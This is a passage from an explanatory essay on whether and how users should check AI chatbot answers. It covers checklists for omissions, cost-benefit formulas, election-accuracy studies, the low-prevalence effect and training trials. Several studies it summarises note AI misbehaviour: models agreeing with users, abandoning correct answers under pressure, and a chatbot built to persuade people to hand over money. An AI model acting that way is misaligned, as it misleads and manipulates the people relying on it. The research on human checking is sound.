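The reply leaves three questions unanswered, and its answer to the second gives no minimum wait. The fourth question applies to almost any medicine, so the person can write it without knowing that cold remedies contain paracetamol. When they see that the reply doesn't answer it, they can ask the model or check the leaflet.

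Checking the reply against the list won't show that 6 grams is wrong, because the reply does answer that question. Someone who ticks off the items without checking the facts could even feel more confident in a false limit. The separate-step judge in Fox and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness with false additions.

Writing the list before reading the answer probably matters. People who have already read an answer may list only the topics it covers, much as people who saw the shortened fault tree failed to think of the battery. In Fox and colleagues' version with separate steps, the model also wrote its list without seeing the note.

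A user who doesn't know enough to list what a complete answer should cover can borrow a list, for instance from the headings of a medicine leaflet or an official guide to the same task. They could also ask a model for a list in a new chat, without showing it the answer, but that list may have gaps too, and the model may leave out the same thing both times. *OmitEHR* instead uses summaries that doctors wrote in the past to learn which kinds of information they considered worth including.

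A long list can cause false alarms, because a good answer doesn't have to mention everything. When Fox and colleagues set their method to flag notes missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of notes with an omission but also flagged 36% of sound ones. Marking the two or three questions whose answers could change what the user does should reduce false alarms. For the person with flu, these would be about the daily limit, the wait between doses and what else they are taking.

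The evidence that this method helps people is limited. In consumer research published in 2006, Kardes and colleagues found that people were less prone to omission neglect if they thought about their criteria before reading a product description. This is close to the method here, but the participants were judging products, not AI answers. Fox and colleagues found stronger results, but for AI judges that could make the list from a full transcript, which chatbot users don't have. To test the method directly, researchers could plant omissions in some AI answers and ask half of a group of users to write their requirements before reading the answers. They could then count the gaps people find and the unnecessary caveats they demand.

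## When is checking worth the effort?

A check is worth the effort when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the time it takes and the harm of rejecting good answers by mistake. If the model is usually right and little depends on the answer, accepting it unchecked can be the better choice, as Shaw and Nave said of the puzzles in their experiments.

There is some evidence for this outside the laboratory. About one in eight UK voters turned to chatbots around an election, and *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports little evidence that using them made people less informed. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test by the American public radio network NPR, chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One person NPR interviewed said a teacher would be "ecstatic"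 if students did as well with a search engine.

### A rule for a single answer

A person should check an answer when

p·d·L > k + (1 − p)·f·M

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- d is the error detection rate.
- L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, beyond what it would cost to fix.
- k is the cost of checking.
- f is the false alarm rate.
- M is the loss from rejecting a right answer.

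The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, and the right side is its average cost.

Suppose someone wants to use an AI answer in a report. A check takes 5 minutes, an uncaught error wastes 200 minutes later, and rejecting a right answer wastes 20. The person catches 70% of errors and rejects 9% of right answers, close to the rates of people who had the full article in the Australian experiment.

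| Chance of error | Minutes the check saves | Minutes the check costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.0 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 2.8 | 6.8 | −4.0 |

The break-even error rate is (k + f·M) / (d·L + f·M), which is about 4.8% here. It depends heavily on how much time an uncaught error wastes. If an uncaught error wasted only 20 minutes, checking would save time overall only when more than 43% of answers were wrong. If it wasted 2,000 minutes, checking would save time at an error rate of 0.5%.

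For the person with flu, checking is much more worthwhile, because the leaflet is quick to read and an overdose can be very harmful. Suppose reading it takes a minute, catches 95% of wrong doses and causes false alarms 1% of the time. Even if we count an overdose as only 2,000 minutes lost and a false alarm as 20, checking would save time on average if more than about one answer in 1,600 were wrong.

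A poor checker can do harm even when checking takes no time. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, people rejected correct short answers slightly more often than wrong ones. At those rates, if 5% of answers were wrong and the losses were the same as in the report example, a check would save about 2.5 minutes on average but waste 5.4 minutes on false alarms.

False alarms also matter more as errors become rarer. When 20% of answers are wrong, Ben, who rejects answers readily, gains slightly more from each check than Ana (23 minutes against 21). When 5% are wrong, Ana roughly breaks even and Ben loses more than 5 minutes per check.

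### How long to spend on a check

The rule treats a check as a fixed task, but people can also decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. In the model, finding an error, if there is one, takes κ minutes on average, and each extra minute has the same chance of finding any error that remains. An uncaught error wastes c minutes, and a caught one takes R minutes to repair.

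It is best to stop checking when the chance that an error remains has fallen to κ / (c − R). At that point, another minute of checking would save an average of one minute later. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, this is about 0.85%. The ideal checker would spend about 12 minutes on a draft from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if the model is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts would still contain an error. A better model therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time.

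In this example, people who think a model is ten times more reliable than it is save about 12 minutes of work per task, but the extra errors leave them with an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. This assumes a true error rate above about 8.5%. People who think the model is ten times less reliable than it is lose only 7 minutes, but the calculation leaves out false alarms, which would increase this loss.

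Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers, not people, by having them check financial briefs with nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they were given the true rate. The share of briefs in which they let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%.

### How often are current models wrong?

Anyone using the rule needs an estimate of p, and published estimates vary widely even for a single subject such as elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how researchers tested seven AI products with questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. NPR covered the results in November 2026.

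For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models in June 2026 with web search switched on. They asked about voting rules in ten US states, then asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a third test, by the startup Forum AI. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers.

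| Questions | Faulty answers | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading election claims (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 4% or less for every model | Agreeing with the claim |
| All election questions (Gardner) | 5.1% | A clear factual error |
| Voting rules (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 12% | Outdated or inaccurate |
| Voting logistics (Gardner) | 13.9% | Outdated or inaccurate |
| Foreign propaganda (NPR) | About 25% | Failing to debunk the claim correctly |
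| Voting rules (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 29% | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete |
| Elections (Forum AI, in Bloomberg) | Nearly 36% | At least one factual error |

The 12% and 29% figures describe the same answers. The difference is mostly answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. A user who cares about omissions should therefore assume a higher p than one who cares only about false statements.

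Some errors would also do more harm than others. Only 5.9% of the answers on voting logistics in Gardner's sample could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Current models rarely agreed with misleading claims about elections, so p is low for that failure. For the whole task, p is still above zero, because two of the models gave vague or hedged replies to about a fifth of these questions.

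These rates may be higher than those for most factual questions, because voting rules differ between states and change often. De la Fuente and colleagues chose some of their states because the rules had changed recently. A rate of unsupported claims, such as the one in nine in AI Overviews, can't be used as p either, because some unsupported claims are true.

### When errors cluster

An average error rate can lead people to check the wrong answers. In Gardner's sample, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit behind the study said it got similar results on the website.

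If an uncaught error in the report example wasted 50 minutes instead, the break-even rate would be about 18%. Based on the average of 13.9%, nobody should check, but based on the separate rates, people who use Claude or Copilot for these questions should check and people who use ChatGPT shouldn't.

Errors can also be more common in some languages than in others. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones. Someone who relied on the English figure would trust Spanish answers too much.

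Knowing where errors cluster can save a lot of time. Suppose 90 of 100 answers each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other ten each have a 31% chance, an average of 4%. With the original losses, checking all 100 would waste nearly two hours overall, while checking only the risky ten would save about six.

Checking only the risky answers works if the user can identify them beforehand. For voting questions, recent rule changes and local details are reasonable signs of risk. Users can find similar signs in their own work by keeping a record of past errors.

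### Rare errors are easier to miss

The rule also assumes that the detection rate stays the same as errors become rarer. Research on visual search suggests that it may fall. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that people missed a larger share of the tools when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms at 2%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

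Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In one test, radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Over many months, researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal work, where cancer was rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers there, more than twice the share they missed in the test.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true increase in the evidence people needed may be somewhat smaller than the average.

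Suppose a better model reduces errors from 20% to 2% of answers, and Ana's criterion (c) rises from 0.4 to 1.4. If her sensitivity stayed the same, she would catch about 32% of errors instead of 70%. In 1,000 answers, she would miss about 14 of 20 errors, compared with 60 of 200 before. Her work would still contain fewer errors with the better model, but her checks would be much less useful. Part of this shift would be sensible, because when errors are rare, most answers that look suspicious are right.

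Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) emphasises haste, because people respond faster when targets are rare and avoid many of the misses if they can correct their responses.

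The effect may be weaker when people read AI answers, because chatbot users seldom learn whether they judged an answer correctly. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people got this feedback after each trial. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, they become more willing to report a category as it becomes rarer. Judging AI answers may be closer to those tasks than to searching a picture. But Dewis and colleagues found the effect even without feedback, so a lack of feedback doesn't guarantee that chatbot users will avoid it.

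No published experiment seems to have varied the share of errors in AI text and measured how many of them people catch. In many of the experiments described earlier, between 30% and 50% of the AI's answers were wrong. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text, people will catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use than they did in those experiments.

A related problem is that people become complacent when a system is reliable. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research showing that operators verify an automated system's work less as its failure rate falls. Unlike people who miss rare errors while looking for them (the low-prevalence effect), complacent people may not look at all. Similarly, *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* notes that people mention the rarity of counterfeits as an important reason for not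 checking banknotes.

Telling people how often an AI is wrong may not be enough to keep them alert. In one visual search experiment, people's error rates depended on how often targets actually appeared, not on how often the researchers said they would. Other research found that both experience and expectations matter.

### When the model knows more than the user

When an answer goes beyond what a user knows, the user can't judge it by whether it sounds right, but can still make some checks that require little knowledge of the subject.

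| Check | What the user needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Inputs whose correct results are known | Faults the tests don't trigger, such as a security hole |
| Comparing with a source | A source they have reason to trust | Mistakes in the source, and relevant facts it leaves out |
| Testing consistency | A second answer, or another model's review | Errors that both share |
| Asking an expert | Time, access and perhaps money | Problems caused by details the user didn't mention |

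*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing people search results helped them detect a model's false statements. A user can also recalculate a total from the original figures without understanding the theory behind them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends recalculating totals in a procedure for human oversight, along with working out the answer independently and introducing a known error.

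A user could test a reviewing model by changing one correct figure in a copy of an answer and asking the model to look for mistakes. If it misses the planted error, its approval of the original is weak evidence that the original is correct.

AI reviewers can be useful, but they vary a lot in how many errors they find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Each additional reviewer may also add false alarms, which the experiment didn't measure, so it can't show whether combining several reviewers is worthwhile.

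Whether a check is worth the effort also depends on the type of error. In *Cross-Context Review*, an AI reviewer working in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors but only 13% of contextual ones. With the costs and false alarm rate from the report example, a check that caught 48% of errors would be worth the effort once the error rate reached about 7%. If it caught only 13%, the error rate would have to reach about 24%.

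Other checks mostly require expertise. Someone without it may be unable to tell whether a specialist argument skips a necessary step, or whether the answer lacks a caveat that any professional would include.

An expert can make those judgements, but consulting one often takes longer. If it takes an hour and the other numbers in the report example stay the same, it is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 44%. If an uncaught error wastes 2,000 minutes, that threshold falls to about 4%. Asking a pharmacist is an exception, because it is free and takes little time, and the stakes can be high.

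### Skill and accountability

The rule can undervalue checking because it considers one answer at a time. People who stop checking may lose the ability to do it, leaving them without a backup when the model fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found a certain kind of growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences in patients or in effort may explain some of the drop.

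Gan and Gan also use a numerical model to show how good tools could have this effect. In the model, an organisation with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but has little reason to pay for routine human practice. When the checker first fails, the staff detect only 21.5%. With a less informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, because practice costs more than they expect it to save.

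The rule can include skill by adding the value of practice to the left side. In the report example, when 2% of answers are wrong, a check takes about 4 minutes more than it saves, so it would break even if the practice were worth 4 minutes. But people don't need to check everything to stay in practice. US airline pilots, for example, must make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. Gan and Gan suggest that exercises could replace some routine work.

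Accountability also affects the calculation, because the person who skips a check may not suffer the consequences of an error. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft. One spends 34 minutes on it and fixes two wrong figures, while the other approves it in six. The second analyst seems to have saved 28 minutes but has left the errors for someone else to find. If people count only a tenth of the 200-minute loss in the report example, their break-even error rate rises from 4.8% to 43%. Holding them accountable for errors brings that rate closer to the one that makes sense for everyone affected.

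Checking also provides the evidence people need before they can safely stop checking. Under Lijo's method, a person would need about 61 checked answers in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.8%. That assumes they catch every error. If they catch 70%, they need about 88. The answers should also be typical of the task. A record from one model may not apply to its replacement.

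## Does training make people better at checking?

Training can make people question AI answers more often, but there is little evidence that it helps them tell wrong answers from right ones. In one small randomised trial, students who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses rejected more of its correct answers but did not clearly catch a larger share of its errors. Lessons in checking websites have had better results, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help people check chatbot answers.

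### What would count as success?

A course works if its students catch more errors without a matching rise in false alarms. Suppose a class catches 50% of wrong answers before a course and 70% afterwards. If it rejects 10% of right answers both times, its sensitivity (d′) has risen from about 1.3 to 1.8. If it instead rejects 22% of right answers afterwards, d′ is still about 1.3 and the students have only become more suspicious, even though detection rose by 20 points and false alarms by just 12.

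The improvement should also last and carry over to new tasks. Someone who does well an hour after a lesson may simply remember that the teacher told them to look for mistakes. Few studies of AI teaching test all of this, and some only ask people how much they think they have learned.

### Short lessons about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) measured how often students accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers and how often they rejected its correct ones. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One only introduced ChatGPT, while the other also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

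| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |

The last two rows are calculated from the group averages. Only the rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant. A trial with 36 students could easily miss a real improvement in error detection, but these results suggest that training made students more suspicious without improving their judgement.

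Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they then solved the puzzle only about a third of the time. Thinking longer didn't clearly help either. Students who spent more time on wrong solutions rejected more of them, but the same was true of right solutions.

Students spent an average of about four minutes on the full text, so the trial is weak evidence about longer courses. Some earlier experiments with short texts had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment in which a warning that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance, and a 2023 experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. But they note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

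Learning to write good prompts doesn't necessarily help people recognise bad answers. In a 2023 experiment included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, some management consultants received an overview of prompting, but it didn't protect them from errors on a task beyond the model's abilities. That model is long out of date, but a confident wrong answer can still mislead someone who writes excellent prompts.

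### A workshop for teenagers

A longer lesson had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, and pupils practised judging whether a prompt contained what the model needed and whether the reply was good enough.

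Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with an AI model. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
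| Average final mark out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest change was in follow-up questions. When the model was likely to give a poor answer, pupils who had attended the workshop asked them about twice as often. They also scored higher at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (a d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but the difference could be due to chance. They judged the model's answers better too, in that their verdicts matched the quality of the prompt more closely.

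The workshop may not have caused all of these differences. The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The problems mostly tested whether pupils noticed context missing from a question. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources, so the study provides no evidence about that.

### Learning to resist agreement and persuasion

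In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to teach people to get more independent advice from a model. The 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by importance for surviving an imaginary emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final version.

All participants watched a video that mentioned models' tendency to agree with users. One group then received general prompting tips, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. Afterwards, the model was less likely to put the second group's wrong items in the positions that group had given them. But it still repeated wrong items about as often, and the group's final rankings were no more accurate.

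LLMimic is a more playful tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between pairs of replies, and they get a score for how well they do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to this tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a charity, give it money for no particular cause or book a featured hotel.

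People who took the LLMimic tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who watched a video, a result that only just reached statistical significance. The tutorial group was less easily persuaded in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the tutorial may partly have made people more resistant in general. However, among those who agreed to pay, the tutorial group offered more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause than the video group did.

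People also rated their own AI literacy higher after the tutorial, at 55 out of 70 compared with 51. The researchers didn't test whether people could detect wrong answers. Someone can turn down a sales pitch and still believe a wrong answer about a drug dose, so the trial is evidence about persuasion rather than any of the three checks.

### Feeling more capable

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a much longer course, which ran for 13 weeks at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. Students practised verifying AI output at every stage of a literature review. Between surveys taken before and after the course, their confidence in detecting hallucinations rose by 1.45 standard deviations, a very large increase. But the surveys don't show whether students found more false claims.

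Confidence can be a misleading sign of skill. Clerc and colleagues found almost no relation between pupils' final marks and their self-rated knowledge of AI or attitudes towards it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. A course that raises confidence faster than skill could lead people to check less.

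Training can improve at least one related skill, telling real images from AI-made ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports that analysts got better at this after training. It also describes earlier training on pictures of faces, which helped people spot the fakes but made them doubt more of the real photographs. Puppart and Aru's students also came to doubt more of ChatGPT's correct answers. Learning to see flaws in pictures is unlikely to help people check text, because a false sentence can look just like a true one.

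### Lateral reading in the classroom

The idea of teaching lateral reading came from Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew's observations of students, historians and professional fact-checkers judging websites. The fact-checkers soon left each site to check it elsewhere, and they reached more accurate verdicts in less time, according to *ReadProbe* (2023).

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested whether schools could teach this habit. They trained high school teachers, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a course on government. Education Week (2020) describes what appears to be the same trial, with about 460 students in six schools. The researchers randomly chose three of the schools to receive the lessons.

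Students who had the lessons became better at judging whether online content was credible. The improvement was statistically significant, but not necessarily large. This is stronger evidence than a rise in confidence, because the students had to evaluate real material. But with only six schools, differences between the schools could explain part of the result. The students took the second test at the end of the semester, so the trial can't show whether they still read laterally a year later.

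*Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students learned to evaluate internet sources critically in an online course without live classes. It also cites earlier studies in which in-person teaching helped students from middle school to college. Together, these studies make lateral reading the best-supported skill to teach for checking sources, at least on ordinary websites.

Lessons on checking chatbot answers would need to teach students how to pick out a claim, find a source the chatbot didn't choose, and judge the search results. Just telling students to search more could backfire, since searching made people more likely to believe false news articles in Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

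*ReadProbe* demonstrates a tool that uses a language model to support lateral reading, but it does not test whether teaching people to check claims works. A trial could give trained and untrained students a mix of true and false chatbot claims, count how often each group accepts false claims and rejects true ones, and repeat the test some months later.

### Four weeks with an AI fact-checker

Using an AI to check facts might also teach people to check for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this at the MIT Media Lab in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. They had 67 people judge whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks.

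In each session, people first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with just before | +21.3 points on average |
| New items just after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
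| Items at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points |

People were much more accurate with the chatbot's help, but there was no sign that they learned to do without it. The 6.8-point fall could be due to chance. The 15-point decline is between the first and last sessions, and both scores come from items that people judged right after using the chatbot. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (MIT News, June 2026) incorrectly described it as a comparison with the time before the study started.

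A fall that appears only after people use the AI may be temporary, because they may have been tired or less alert after letting the chatbot do the work. The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, so some of the fall could come from boredom or harder items. The study is weak evidence that AI use damages people's skills, though it is fairly good evidence that this kind of help doesn't build them quickly.

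The decline was almost entirely in spotting fakes. Accuracy on real items hardly changed, so people weren't just guessing more. The researchers had also removed the six items, out of 55, that the chatbot got wrong, so relying on it was sensible during the experiment and participants had no chance to learn when to doubt it.

About a quarter of the participants came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot false information. Rani and colleagues contrast this with the fall in accuracy. But the fall is an average for the whole group, so some of those who felt they were improving may have been right.

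### An AI that asks

Rani and colleagues also compared what the chatbot did in different conversations. A chatbot might tell someone that a picture is fake and list the evidence, or it might ask, "What do you notice about the shadows?" and let the person work it out. Danry told MIT News that an AI that gives direct answers is more likely to make people rely on it, while one that asks questions is better at helping them learn. He called the choice "very much a trade-off between speed and effort".

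When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards. The correlation with later accuracy was 0.29, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers tested many such strategies, so one or two results of this size could easily appear by chance.

Guiding questions had an even stronger correlation (0.46) with people's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session. People may have learned from earlier sessions, or the chatbot may have asked more questions of those who were already good at the task. It is plausible that asking helps more than telling, but to establish that, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that asks and others to one that tells.

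Some of the chatbot's questions may do harm. People did worse on new fakes when it had asked how confident they were (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation doesn't show that the question caused this, but it suggests that designers can't assume every question helps people think.

### Making people stop and think

An interface can prompt people to check an answer while they are using it, instead of training them in advance. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors may have to consider an alternative diagnosis, and aviation, where pilots go through checklists.

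In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than ordinary AI explanations did among people making decisions about nutrition. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. People may therefore stop using such interfaces, even if they work well in experiments.

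Ghosh and colleagues looked for a less annoying version. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The rest reviewed the draft without doing either.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining it with the what-if question worked no better than using it alone, and may have worked worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, even though it reduced overreliance less.

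The question about assumptions combines two of the three checks, because an unstated assumption can be a weak step in the reasoning or a sign of missing context. In the flu example, a user who asked about assumptions might realise the answer is only meant for someone who has no other medicine containing paracetamol.

### Warnings and hints

Warnings are much cheaper than forcing people to stop, but their effects are uneven. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers compared ordinary advice with three alternatives:

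- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem.
- Coloured highlighting marked words that the model was less certain about.
- Hints led towards the answer without stating it.

The disclaimer, the highlighting and the hints all tended to make people rely less on the advice, whether it was good or bad. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and only on the logic questions. There were just two of those, so the result may not apply more widely. The highlighting lowered people's opinion of the advice and had the least effect on their behaviour. The hints encouraged people to trust their own answers, but took significantly longer to read and work through.

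None of the alternatives clearly raised people's final accuracy. On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with the model's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

Telling people to be sceptical may not help. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI's advice. The researchers told some participants to question every piece of advice. This hardly changed how they used the advice and, if anything, made them perform slightly worse. People noticed when the AI began to make more errors, and their trust fell. Their trust didn't fully recover when the AI improved, so bad experiences can also lead people to reject good advice later.

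People may also stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, people disliked vague statements such as "AI can make mistakes", which most already knew. They preferred direct suggestions such as "double-check for accuracy". The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether the preferred wording leads to more or better checking.

Changes to an interface can also make people more likely to accept AI advice without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. In one version, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. In a richer version, they followed more of the correct advice (77.4%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%).

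Sensitivity was low in both cases, with a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.4. The richer version still led to more correct decisions, because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been wrong most of the time, the same change would have led to fewer correct decisions.

### Practice with planted errors

People may learn more from finding out which errors they missed than from hearing that errors exist. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, payment and immediate feedback together made people much better at choosing which advice to follow. Practice on planted errors could provide the same kind of feedback, because the teacher knows which answers are wrong.

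*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a course that planted errors in chatbots the students had built. When a student tested a chatbot, a second model graded the instructions the student had written for it. If the instructions were unclear, too vague or inconsistent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it wrong but still fluent. The interface didn't show that this was happening, and students couldn't turn it off.

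The system gave students realistic errors to find, but it stopped planting them once a student's instructions were good enough, so students might conclude that a well-instructed chatbot doesn't make mistakes. Students who wrote better instructions also saw fewer errors and so got less practice. It would be safer to plant errors at random and reveal them afterwards.

Like Peh and colleagues' test, a good exercise should also include correct answers that look suspicious, and it should show people when they have rejected one. The main drawback is the preparation, since someone has to write plausible errors and make sure the other answers are right. Students may also resent hidden errors, especially if a false claim ends up in their work before anyone tells them it is false.

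Practice may not carry over fully to everyday use, where errors are usually rarer. No trial seems to have trained people on planted errors in chatbot answers and then measured, weeks later, how often they missed errors and rejected correct answers in their ordinary work.

### Anthropic's exercises

Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* suggests three activities for teams. Two of them take 15 minutes and the last takes 10:

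- In the iteration challenge, each person sends at least three follow-up messages that refine, dispute or redirect Claude's first response.
- In "spot the gap", the group reviews something Claude has made on a subject they know well, looking for errors, omissions and unchecked assumptions.
- In "set the terms", each person writes instructions for how Claude should work with them, such as when to disagree.

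These are untested proposals. The iteration challenge would produce more follow-up messages, but a message that disputes a correct answer could make the answer worse. "Spot the gap" is closer to the skill people need. Choosing a familiar subject makes errors easier to find, but people may not be able to do the same with an unfamiliar one. A team could make the exercise more informative by planting a few known errors and counting how many correct passages people object to.

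Lack of expertise was also the most common barrier in interviews that Anthropic published in September 2026. An AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for its courses, most of them experienced users. The interviews produced 18 substantial accounts of missing one of Claude's errors, and half of the people who gave one said it had changed how they work. Some now make Claude quote its source before it gives advice, while others approve each step of a long task separately. These accounts come from motivated users and don't show whether the changes work.

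Anthropic has also published an add-on that makes Claude pause after a complex task to suggest further checks. After trying it with a few companies, Anthropic says "directional evidence" suggests these pauses increase discernment. It gives no figures but plans proper studies. These should measure whether people find more errors, because users could respond to every suggestion and still miss the mistakes.

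### A routine for each check

The three routines below combine the most promising steps from the research on reasoning, sources and omissions. "Good" means experiments have directly tested the step or the reason for it. "Partial" means the evidence comes from a different task or from a study without a comparison group. Nobody has tested any of the routines as a whole.

To question the reasoning:

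| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask "why?" and check each step against something outside the chat | Untested as a method for users |
| Ask what the answer assumes | Partial: it reduced overreliance when people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks |
| Lay out a long calculation so that each number is easy to follow | Partial: diagrams helped students find faulty steps in maths solutions |
| If the model changes its answer under pressure, look it up before accepting either version | Good: many tests show that models abandon right answers as well as wrong ones |

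To check the facts:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Start with the claim that would do the most harm if it were false | Untested, though it follows from weighing costs and benefits |
| Find a source the model didn't choose, and see what others say about it | Partial: lessons in lateral reading helped students judge websites |
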